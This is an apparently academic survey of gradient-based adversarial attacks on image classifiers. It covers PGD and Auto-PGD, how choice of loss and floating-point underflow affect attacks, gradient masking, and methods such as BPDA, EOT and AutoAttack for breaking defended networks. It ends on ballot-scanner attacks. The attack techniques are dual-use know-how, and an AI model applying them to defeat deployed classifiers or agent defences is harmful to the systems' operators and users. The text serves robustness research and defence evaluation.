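Because so little had been proved about trained networks, Mądry and colleagues studied them experimentally. They ran PGD on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained on PGD examples. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers.

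The runs found different perturbations. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so an attack that used only that gradient could not have found them.

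From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. Deng and colleagues offer partial theoretical support, because in their random networks the local maxima cluster more tightly when the inputs and the budget are scaled down together.

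The experiment shows that PGD runs from different random starts reach similar maxima, which is weaker than the conjecture. If none of 100,000 runs finds a much higher maximum, then with 95% confidence, random starts lead to one less than about 3 times in 100,000. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a much higher maximum may still exist. An attack that chooses its steps differently might reach it more often. Only an exact method, which is feasible for small networks, can show how far PGD falls short of the true maximum.

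Attacks that reach similar losses can also produce different labels, since a slightly higher loss may be enough to change the label of an image close to the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST show this effect. With ε = 0.3, their trained network kept 93.2% robust accuracy against one run of 40 steps, 91.8% against one run of 100 steps, 90.4% against 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. The strongest attack fooled the network on about 390 more of MNIST's 10,000 test images than the weakest, but needed up to 2,000 gradients per image instead of 40.

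### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein developed Auto-PGD because the results of ordinary PGD depended heavily on its step size. In their tests, ordinary PGD reached a plateau after a few iterations unless its steps were extremely small, and such small steps didn't give better results. It also used the same step size regardless of the number of iterations or whether the loss was still rising. In Auto-PGD, the attacker chooses only the number of iterations, and the algorithm sets the step size as it runs.

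The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the ℓ∞ ball, so it can cross the whole ball. Each update also uses momentum. The algorithm computes an ordinary projected step, then moves by 0.75 times that step plus 0.25 times its previous move, and projects again. This keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and the gaps between later ones shrink from 19% to a minimum of 6%. A run of 100 iterations has checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The algorithm halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

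- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. An attack that raises the loss slightly over three steps and undoes the whole gain on the fourth would always pass the first test without making progress. Whenever the algorithm halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. The search therefore explores the region with large steps early on, then refines the best point found with smaller ones.

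In 2020, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. All ran for the same number of iterations. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Most of the exceptions were networks with unreliable gradients, on which the fixed step of 2ε worked best. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the most successful fixed version, which had momentum and a step of ε/4.

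These results count against a strict reading of the conjecture, since Auto-PGD uses the same gradients and usually finds more adversarial examples. They fit a looser reading better, because the average gap was under one percentage point. Replacing cross-entropy with another loss made a larger difference than changing the step rule.

### What attack trajectories show

Robust accuracy depends only on whether an attack succeeds, not on the path it takes. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the whole paths of attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. He trained a network with two convolutional layers in three ways: on ordinary images, on a mix of ordinary and PGD images with ε = 0.1, and on the same kind of mix with ε = 0.2. The table gives the accuracy of each trained network under PGD with 20 steps and three random starts.

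| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

To study the attacks' paths, Durgule ran single attacks with ε = 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss levelled off before the twentieth step on all three networks. On the ordinary network, most attacks succeeded at the first step. The two PGD-trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.39 and 0.44, although their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. But he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust, so one would expect similar curves. Curves at ε = 0.2 would have been a fairer test.

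He also measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.76 on the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 on the one trained at ε = 0.2, although the two networks were about equally hard to attack at this budget. Steady gradients are therefore neither necessary for robustness nor a sign of it, at least for this small network and single dataset.

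### Pixel-sparse budgets

Some threat models let the attacker change at most k pixels, but by any amount. The set of allowed perturbations isn't convex. If one perturbation changes k pixels and another changes k different ones, their average changes 2k pixels. The convergence results above for convex sets therefore don't apply.

Projection is still easy to compute. The attacker keeps the k pixels whose changes matter most to the distance and resets the rest. But a small step has little effect on which pixels the attack uses. Once k pixels have large changes, the next projection erases a small change to any other pixel, even if that pixel would have been a better choice.

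A second problem with larger steps is that the gradient predicts their effects poorly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that if a pixel has C colour channels and the margin's gradient with respect to that pixel changes at a rate of at most λ, the linear prediction for a full change to the pixel is wrong by at most λC/2. For a change of 8/255 per channel, the same kind of bound is about 1,000 times smaller. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks.

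A version of PGD that projects onto the k-pixel set did badly in the same experiments. On an ordinary ImageNet network with k = 50, it left 48.2% of the images correctly classified, while a combination of three specialised attacks left 2.6%. One of the three is a random search that ignores gradients and keeps a change only if it improves the attacker's loss. On two networks trained against sparse attacks, the random search left 35% and 61% of images correctly classified, while the two gradient-based attacks in the combination left 75% to 84%.

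The attack proposed in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap and what values to give them, then runs the network on the result and keeps the swap only if the loss has improved. In 17 of 18 main settings, it beat the three-attack combination or came within one percentage point of it. A version that accepted every proposed swap, as PGD accepts every step, left 9 to 29 percentage points more images correctly classified.

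## How the loss function decides whether the gradient is useful

In Croce and Hein's tests, classifiers attacked by Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss had an average robust accuracy of 54.00%. The average fell to 49.46% when the attack used the negative of the margin instead, and to 48.53% when it used the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), a loss they designed.

Cross-entropy works less well than some other losses for two reasons. When the classifier is very confident, floating-point arithmetic can round the gradient to zero. The gradient can also put too much weight on classes whose scores are far below that of the correct class.

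### The gradient of cross-entropy

Putting the softmax formula into −log p_y gives

L = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_i is p_i. The loss therefore changes at rate p_i as a wrong logit rises, and at rate p_y − 1 as the correct one does. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the pixels:

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + the sum over i ≠ y of p_i∇z_i.

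The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so this is the same as

∇L = the sum over i ≠ y of p_i(∇z_i − ∇z_y).

Each term points in the direction that closes the gap between one wrong class and the correct class, and is weighted by the probability of that wrong class.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the labels nor the gradient. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant c preserves their order, so every input keeps its label and the adversarial examples stay the same. But it changes the direction of the gradient as well as its length, even in exact arithmetic. The gradient becomes c times a sum with new weights, because the softmax of the scaled logits gives different probabilities. The ratio between the weights of two wrong classes i and j becomes exp(c(z_i − z_j)), so a large c puts nearly all the weight on the wrong class with the largest logit,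 and a small c spreads it almost evenly across the wrong classes.

### One classifier at three scales

Suppose the logits for a cat image are 10 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", and we multiply them by 1, 5 or 20. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The numbers it can represent just below 1 are 6 × 10^−8 apart, and the smallest positive number it can represent is about 1.4 × 10^−45. The table gives the weights on the gradients of the three scaled logits.

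| Scale | Gap between top two | Exact weights (cat, dog, truck) | Weights in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −0.0025, 0.0025, 0.00005 | the same |
| 5 | 30 | −9 × 10^−14, 9 × 10^−14, 2 × 10^−22 | 0, 9 × 10^−14, 2 × 10^−22 |
| 20 | 120 | −8 × 10^−53, 8 × 10^−53, 1 × 10^−87 | 0, 0, 0 |

At a gap of 6 the gradient is small but sound. The rounding error in 1 − p_y is a few parts in 100,000.

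At a gap of 30, the probability of "cat" differs from 1 by less than the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers, so it rounds to exactly 1 and the "cat" term disappears from the gradient. The attack still raises the "dog" logit but no longer accounts for changes in the "cat" logit. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises "dog" at rate 1 and "cat" at rate 3. The attacker should darken this pixel, but following the computed gradient would brighten it. This rounding error starts to remove the "cat" term at a gap of about 17. A program could avoid the error by computing the weight on "cat" as minus the sum of the other probabilities, which is mathematically equal but doesn't require subtracting 1.

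At a gap of 120, the other probabilities are too small to represent, so the computer replaces them with zero (underflow) and the whole gradient is zero. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the threshold for underflow at a gap of about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit.

### What the sign step can repair

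The sign step of FGSM and PGD discards the size of each gradient entry, so an entry of 10^−13 moves its pixel as far as an entry of 1. But the sign of zero is zero, so a pixel with a zero entry doesn't move. If every entry is zero, the attack never leaves its starting point, and the measured robust accuracy is the ordinary accuracy.

The ℓ2 step, which divides the gradient by its length, can fail sooner because computing the length means squaring the entries. In 32-bit arithmetic, the square of any entry smaller in magnitude than about 10^−23 underflows.

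An attack that adds the raw gradient instead of its sign loses this protection, which weakens it far more with cross-entropy than with the margin. In the example at scale 1, the cross-entropy weights are about 400 times smaller than the margin's weights of 1, so the steps are about 400 times shorter. At scale 5 the image doesn't change, because adding 10^−13 to a pixel value of 0.7 rounds back to 0.7. Comparing losses under such an attack would mostly measure step length.

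### Networks with extreme logits

Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects an attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method called neural level sets. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits made the attack much more effective without changing the classifier's decisions.

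Yu and Xu plotted the gap between the top two logits for the same network. Most of the gaps were far above 103, and the plot extends to about 25,000. In their own tests, PGD with cross-entropy left 79.12% of the images correctly classified, slightly below the network's 81.30% accuracy without an attack. With the negative of the margin as the loss, the same attack left 40.07% correctly classified.

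Dividing the logits doesn't always solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defence that trains a network to place each image near a fixed centre for its class. The logits are minus the distances to the centres. The largest was typically near 0 and the others near −200, a gap wide enough to cause underflow. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced the accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and minimised the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn, which brought the accuracy below 0.5%.

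Croce and Hein attacked a network trained by the same method. The network still classified 89.48% of the images correctly when Auto-PGD used the cross-entropy loss, but 0.49% when it used the DLR loss.

Unstable arithmetic can also occur in the steps applied to a network's outputs. Another defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied combines many two-way classifiers and compares their outputs with a code word for each class. Its implementation passed each classifier's output through a sigmoid, took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm for the cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and switched to a margin loss. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 20%, compared with the 57% that the defence's designers had reported. Attacking each wrong class separately, with five random starts per class, reduced it to below 5%.

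### Margin losses

The Carlini–Wagner loss is the negative of the margin:

L = (the highest wrong logit) − z_y.

If j is the runner-up, the gradient of this loss is ∇z_j − ∇z_y. The loss contains no exponentials, so it doesn't underflow when the classifier is confident. Multiplying the logits by c multiplies the gradient by c, which doesn't change a sign step. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient in principle.

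The drawback is that the loss ignores every class except two. This causes the most trouble in targeted attacks, where the loss becomes the highest logit other than the target's, minus the target's logit. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, followed one such attack on a CIFAR-10 image. Two other classes alternated as the one with the highest logit, because lowering one let the other rise, and the target's logit never exceeded both. To see how common this was, they counted how often the label changed to the same class before the attack succeeded or ended. At some budget, this happened at least ten times for 226 of 512 images on one robust network and for 265 on another.

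Their remedy, the minimal-difference loss, pushes down every class that is above the target t:

L = the sum over i of max(0, z_i + δ − z_t),

which the attacker minimises. The constant δ = 10^−15 is there to break ties. It suits 64-bit arithmetic, but adding it to a 32-bit logit of ordinary size changes nothing. Exact ties are rare, so this probably matters little. Auto-PGD found 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples on average with this loss than with the established ones, depending on the dataset and network. Among the established losses, the Carlini–Wagner loss had been the best on six of seven CIFAR-10 networks, so the problem with alternating classes doesn't make it a poor choice overall.

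One can also take the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

L = (the highest wrong probability) − p_y.

Like the Carlini–Wagner loss, this probability-margin loss is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong, but every class affects it through the softmax, which reintroduces the exponentials. With two classes, its gradient has weight 2p_1p_2, which is largest at the decision boundary and approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident. In the example, the "cat" term disappears at a gap of 30 and the whole gradient at 120, as with cross-entropy.

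### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that stays the same under both shifting and scaling, as the label does. They divided the margin by another difference of logits:

DLR = −(z_y − the highest wrong logit) / (the highest logit − the third-highest logit).

For the cat image, the loss is −6/10 = −0.6 at every scale. It lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct, and is positive only when the label is wrong. It requires at least three classes and does not depend on any logits below the third largest.

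The denominator also affects the direction of the attack. Let a, b and c be the top three logits, with a belonging to the correct class. Differentiating −(a − b)/(a − c) gives them weights proportional to −(b − c), (a − c) and −(a − b). For the logits 10, 4 and 0, these are −4, 10 and −6, so the attack pushes the third class, "truck", down harder than the correct class, "cat". If the second and third logits tie, the weight on the correct class is zero. Croce and Hein intended the denominator to favour points where the runner-up has caught up with the correct class and left the third behind, but an attack can also use its early steps to separate the two wrong classes.

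The targeted version replaces the numerator with z_y − z_t and the third-highest logit with the average of the third and fourth. Without the averaging, the loss would always equal −1 while the target was in third place. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest wrong classes, with five untargeted runs from random starts. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, by up to 12 points. Part of this gain may come from using nine runs instead of five.

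Whether DLR or the Carlini–Wagner loss gives the stronger attack depends on the network. Croce and Hein found that the Carlini–Wagner loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual networks and never more than 5 points better. In Yu and Xu's 40 comparisons across four datasets, the Carlini–Wagner loss was stronger in 39, usually by less than a point. DLR seems to be mainly a safeguard against occasional severe failures.

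Cross-entropy remains useful against classifiers that add randomness to their decisions. If an input only just crosses the decision boundary, its label can change back on the next run, so it helps that cross-entropy keeps lowering the confidence in the correct class after the crossing. In Croce and Hein's tests, it did better than DLR on all nine randomised classifiers.

### Rescaling cross-entropy

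Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits z before applying it. Let Δ be the gap between the two highest logits. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), is the cross-entropy of the scaled logits Tz/Δ with T = 1. The attack recomputes Δ at every iteration but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The gap between the top two scaled logits is then always 1, so the gradient can't underflow just because the classifier is confident. Shifting or scaling the logits doesn't change MIFPE, and every class contributes to it.

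Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change any of the losses in the next table. The last column gives each loss's weights on the three logit gradients for the cat image at scale 1, relative to the weight on "dog".

| Loss | Effect of multiplying all logits by c | Classes used | Weights (cat, dog, truck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Changes size and direction of gradient | All | −1.02, 1, 0.02 |
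| Carlini–Wagner | Changes size only | Two | −1, 1, 0 |
| Probability margin | Changes size and direction | All | −1.01, 1, 0.01 |
| DLR | None | Three | −0.4, 1, −0.6 |
| MIFPE | None | All | −1.51, 1, 0.51 |

In 100-iteration attacks on CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 or 0.031, MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 to 7.6 points more than cross-entropy did, except on the neural-level-sets network, where the difference was 39 points. It also beat the Carlini–Wagner loss on all these networks, by up to 2.2 points. Under ℓ2 budgets, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 1.1 points more than cross-entropy did.

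### Whether rounding explains the gains

Underflow explains cross-entropy's weakness on the neural-level-sets network. Yu and Xu argue that ordinary rounding error, without underflow, causes much of its weakness on other networks, but their own results make this doubtful.

They attacked a network trained with TRADES, a robust training method, in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. PGD's result was nearly the same each time. Moving from 32 to 64 bits makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so the attack should have improved if rounding had been holding it back. The gaps on this network were no larger than 10. At a gap of 10, the rounding error in 1 − p_y is about 0.1% of its value, so it can flip the sign of very few gradient entries.

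MIFPE lowered the measured robust accuracy of a network trained with hypersphere embedding from 61.43% to 53.85%, the largest drop on CIFAR-10 after that of the neural-level-sets network. This drop is even harder to explain by rounding, because the network's gaps were below about 1, where the relevant probabilities are easy to represent.

Yu and Xu also plotted the relative error for a two-class problem as they varied T. The error was smallest near T = 1 and grew as T approached 0. They infer from this that rounding hurts the attack near the decision boundary. But in this plot the gradient shrinks because the scaling factor shrinks. In an ordinary attack with cross-entropy, the factor is fixed at 1, and near a two-class boundary the runner-up's probability is close to one half, where the gradient weights are most accurate.

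A more likely explanation is that rescaling changes how the loss weights the classes. Suppose an attack has brought the cat image to logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0. With plain cross-entropy, "truck" receives 29% of the weight on the wrong classes, although it is far behind. The attack can then raise the loss by moving probability to "truck" without ever changing the label, as in version B of the cat image. MIFPE multiplies the logits by 10, which reduces the share of "truck" to about 0.01%. MIFPE behaves almost like the Carlini–Wagner loss close to the boundary and spreads its weight over more classes further away. This would also explain the failed attacks that Yu and Xu traced on the TRADES network, where the margin fell quickly towards zero under cross-entropy and then stayed just above it, but continued past zero under MIFPE.

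Another of their experiments suggests that using more classes makes an attack stronger. They scaled the logits up until the terms for all but the top few classes underflowed, and the attack improved as they lowered the scale to include more classes. But at the larger scales the correct class's own term may also have rounded away, as it did in the example at a gap of 30, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the discarded classes.

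### An error analysis from 2025

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replace the fixed T = 1 with a value t that the program recalculates at each iteration. They call the result T-MIFPE. For an image that the classifier still labels correctly, they bound the relative error of the main term in the gradient by

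E / |c(1 − p_y)∇(z_j − z_y)|,

where c = t/Δ, j is the runner-up and p_y comes from the scaled logits. E is a fixed number that depends only on the arithmetic, such as 2^−23 for 32 bits. The bound is smallest when c(1 − p_y) is largest, which happens at

t = ΔB(B − 1)/(−S).

Here B is the sum of exp(c(z_k − z_max)) over all classes, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_k − z_max. B and S both depend on t, so a program has to solve the equation behind this formula numerically, although the paper describes it as linear in t. With two classes, the equation reduces to t = 1 + exp(−t), which gives t of about 1.28. For the cat image, t is about 1.19.

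The weak point is that E is fixed, while floating-point rounding error is mostly relative. A 32-bit product is accurate to about seven digits whether it is near 1 or near 10^−13. At the example's gap of 30, E is more than a million times larger than the weights, so the bound would allow any error, even though the computed weight on "dog" is correct to about seven digits.

It is right to model the rounding error as fixed for the subtraction 1 − p_y, because p_y is close to 1, where floating-point numbers are evenly spaced. That subtraction destroys the "cat" term. Numbers below about 10^−38, just before underflow, are also evenly spaced, but their spacing is 2^−149 rather than 2^−23. The analysis therefore suits the correct class's weight but greatly overestimates the error in the other weights.

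Even if the theory is correct, T-MIFPE should improve only slightly on MIFPE. For the cat image, changing t from 1 to 1.19 raises c(1 − p_y) by only 2%. In tests across 30 networks, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with MIFPE, and it did slightly worse on both ImageNet networks. The paper claims that T-MIFPE beats the GAMA-PGD attack on every network, but its table shows GAMA-PGD ahead on four.

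The choice of step sizes may matter as much as the new t. Yu and Xu originally tested MIFPE with a different schedule of shrinking steps. On the 29 networks that appear in both papers, T-MIFPE gave a lower robust accuracy than those original results on 12, a higher one on 11 and the same on 6.

Yu and colleagues also analyse attacks that have already succeeded, and targeted attacks. What happens after an attack succeeds doesn't affect robust accuracy, because an image counts as broken as soon as one attack succeeds. They didn't test the targeted version.

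T-MIFPE takes 100 iterations, while AutoAttack takes at least 4,900. On 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ budgets, T-MIFPE came within 0.4 percentage points of AutoAttack's result. On the fifteenth, it left 47.05% of the images correctly classified, compared with 39.76% for AutoAttack.

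## Defences that make gradients uninformative

Underflow in the cross-entropy loss is one of several ways a gradient can become useless for finding adversarial examples, even though the examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, and many proposed defences did well in tests because of it.

### A staircase in one dimension

In a simple example, an image has one pixel of brightness x and the classifier's margin is 5(0.61 − x), so the label is wrong once x exceeds 0.61. The original pixel has x = 0.51, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.15. The margin has a slope of −5 everywhere, so one gradient step takes the pixel to 0.66 and changes the label.

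If the defender rounds x down to a multiple of 0.02 before classifying it, the margin becomes a step function that drops by 0.1 at each multiple. Its slope is zero between the steps and undefined at them. PGD computes a gradient of zero and stays at 0.51, or wherever a random start puts it. The classifier still errs whenever x is 0.62 or more, so the rounding protects only inputs between 0.61 and 0.62.

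An attacker can easily get around this defence in two ways. The first is to compare the margin at two points more than one stair apart. The margin is 0.55 at x = 0.51 and 0.05 at x = 0.61, which gives a slope of −5, the same as without rounding. The second is to apply the rounding when computing the margin but ignore it when computing the gradient. Both methods extend to real images, although the first needs many more runs of the network when there are thousands of pixels.

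### Three ways to lose the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper argued for white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which Athalye and colleagues define as gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. They distinguish three types of obfuscated gradients.

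Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression, or because its arithmetic is unstable. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defended network unchanged on the forward pass but replaces the step that breaks the gradient with a smooth function on the backward pass. Many defences clean up the image while changing it only slightly, and for these the identity function is a good enough substitute. The resulting gradients are less accurate, so the attack usually needs more iterations. When Athalye and colleagues also used the substitute on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

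One such defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six tenths. To compute gradients, the attack replaces entry k of l with the ramp max(0, x − k/l). (The paper describing the attack says that rounding this ramp down gives the encoding, but it must be rounded up, since at x = 0.66 the first entry is 1 and the ramp is 0.56.) The ramp has slope 1 for entries that are already on and slope 0 for the rest. This only roughly approximates how the encoding changes with the pixel, but it was enough to break the defence.

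Defences that make random choices produce stochastic gradients. Each gradient computation uses a different random draw, so a step that works against one draw may fail against the next. Attackers can overcome this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws at every step. Averaging ten draws reduces the noise by a factor of about three. One ImageNet defence resized each picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it to 331 at a random position, which gives only about 12,500 possible patterns. Its designers dismissed an attack over a large set of these patterns as "computationally impossible", but EOT needs just a small sample of them at each step.

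Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a loop that feeds each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one factor per pass, so if each pass halves the gradient, 100 passes shrink it by a factor of about 10^30. Attackers can avoid this problem by reparameterisation. Suppose the loop g replaces an image with a similar, natural-looking one. The attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, writes the image as x = h(z), and searches over z. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can compute the gradient without backpropagating through the loop.

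Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST digit with a similar image that a generative network can produce. Using reparameterisation, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence altered them because its search for a similar image is imperfect. The researchers then used BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images and was their one partial success.

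The table compares the accuracy that the designers of four defences had reported under attack with the accuracy that remained after the new attacks.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Remedy | Designers' figure | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | Shattered and stochastic | BPDA and EOT | Over 60% | 0% |
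| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a generative clean-up loop) | Vanishing | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, or training on attacked images. Combining it with a masking defence can make it less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and so had not learned to resist a stronger one.

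### Defences tested by their own designers

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then chose 13 recently published defences, most of which their designers had tested with adaptive attacks, and broke all 13. This shows that surviving its designer's own adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust. The result doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general, because they picked defences that illustrated different ideas.

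The designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the designers' own and used only known techniques.

K-winners-take-all, one of the 13 defences, is discontinuous by design. It keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the logits jump. Its designers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin and found plateaus separated by jumps. At each of the 100 steps of their attack, they used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the slope of the loss over a wider area. The attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. Their text describes finite differences of the loss, which capture the jumps, but their printed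 formula averages gradients, which would miss them. The formula is probably a mistake.

A second defence rejected an image as adversarial if random noise changed its logits unusually. Its designers tested it with EOT and reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. But PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label, which the detector could detect, and averaging over the noise with EOT did not correct this objective. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a natural image from another class and altered the attacked image to move its logits towards those of the natural image. With EOT added, this attack always changed the label, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

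No single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein had a more modest aim with AutoAttack, which was to provide a fixed test that anyone could run without tuning and that would catch the most common mistakes. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The table gives two measures of how each attack can fail. The first is the largest gap, on any network they tested, between robust accuracy under that attack and under the best single attack. The second is the attack's result on a k-winners-take-all network that classifies 79.28% of images correctly without an attack.

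| Attack | What it searches for | Gradients | Largest gap | Accuracy left on k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | The highest loss within the budget | Yes | 89 points | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | The same, for nine wrong classes in turn | Yes | Under 12 points | 32.34% |
| FAB | The smallest perturbation that changes the label, for nine wrong classes | Yes | 59 points | 79.28% |
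| Square Attack | A better loss, by random search | No | 70 points | 20.44% |

Square Attack uses only the scores that the network returns, and makes up to 5,000 queries. It tries random changes to the input and keeps those that help. On most CIFAR-10 networks it is the weakest of the four attacks, because a good gradient is far more informative than random trials. Its purpose is to attack networks whose gradients are uninformative. Random search can work whether the loss changes smoothly or in steps, as long as some of the changes it tries are big enough to reach the next step. Square Attack was the strongest of the four on the k-winners-take-all network, where FAB had no effect, and on all nine MNIST networks.

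The 13 deterministic classifiers mentioned earlier each lost more than 10 percentage points of their reported robust accuracy in Croce and Hein's 2020 test, and eight of them lost more than 30. The worst, an MNIST network, fell from 64.25% to zero. Croce and Hein also tested nine classifiers with random components, averaging 20 gradients per step in Auto-PGD, and seven of the nine lost more than 10 points. Most networks with ordinary adversarial training lost between 2 and 6 points.

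### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. Each would be impossible or very unlikely if the gradient attack were working properly.

- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too, so should do at least as well.
- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps. The extra steps should only help, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
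- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which receives a single label. If there are ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy cannot then exceed 10%. With a budget of 1 the attacker can replace the image with any other, and it must be zero.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate. The larger permitted region contains the smaller one, so every adversarial example found before is still allowed.
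- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Random directions rarely do much harm in high dimensions, so a working gradient should easily do better.

A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs. Their absence is weak evidence against masking if the only black-box attack tried was a transfer attack, which reuses perturbations computed on another network. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

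Researchers now run some of these checks routinely. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences that clean up images of web pages before an AI agent acts on them. Raising the attack's budget to 128/255, enough to turn any page grey, reduced accuracy to 30% and 35% for two of the defences. This is reassuring only if an agent would also be right about a third of the time on a blank page. The check used only ten pages. Running the attack for longer lowered the accuracy of one defence by 2.5 points and the other by 15, so the original attack on the latter had stopped too early.

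### Masking without a defence

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found gradient masking in networks built without any defence. They trained classifiers, none of which is used in real elections, to decide whether a bubble on a scanned ballot is filled in or blank. They studied an attack in which a ballot printer adds faint marks to empty bubbles so that the scanner counts them as votes.

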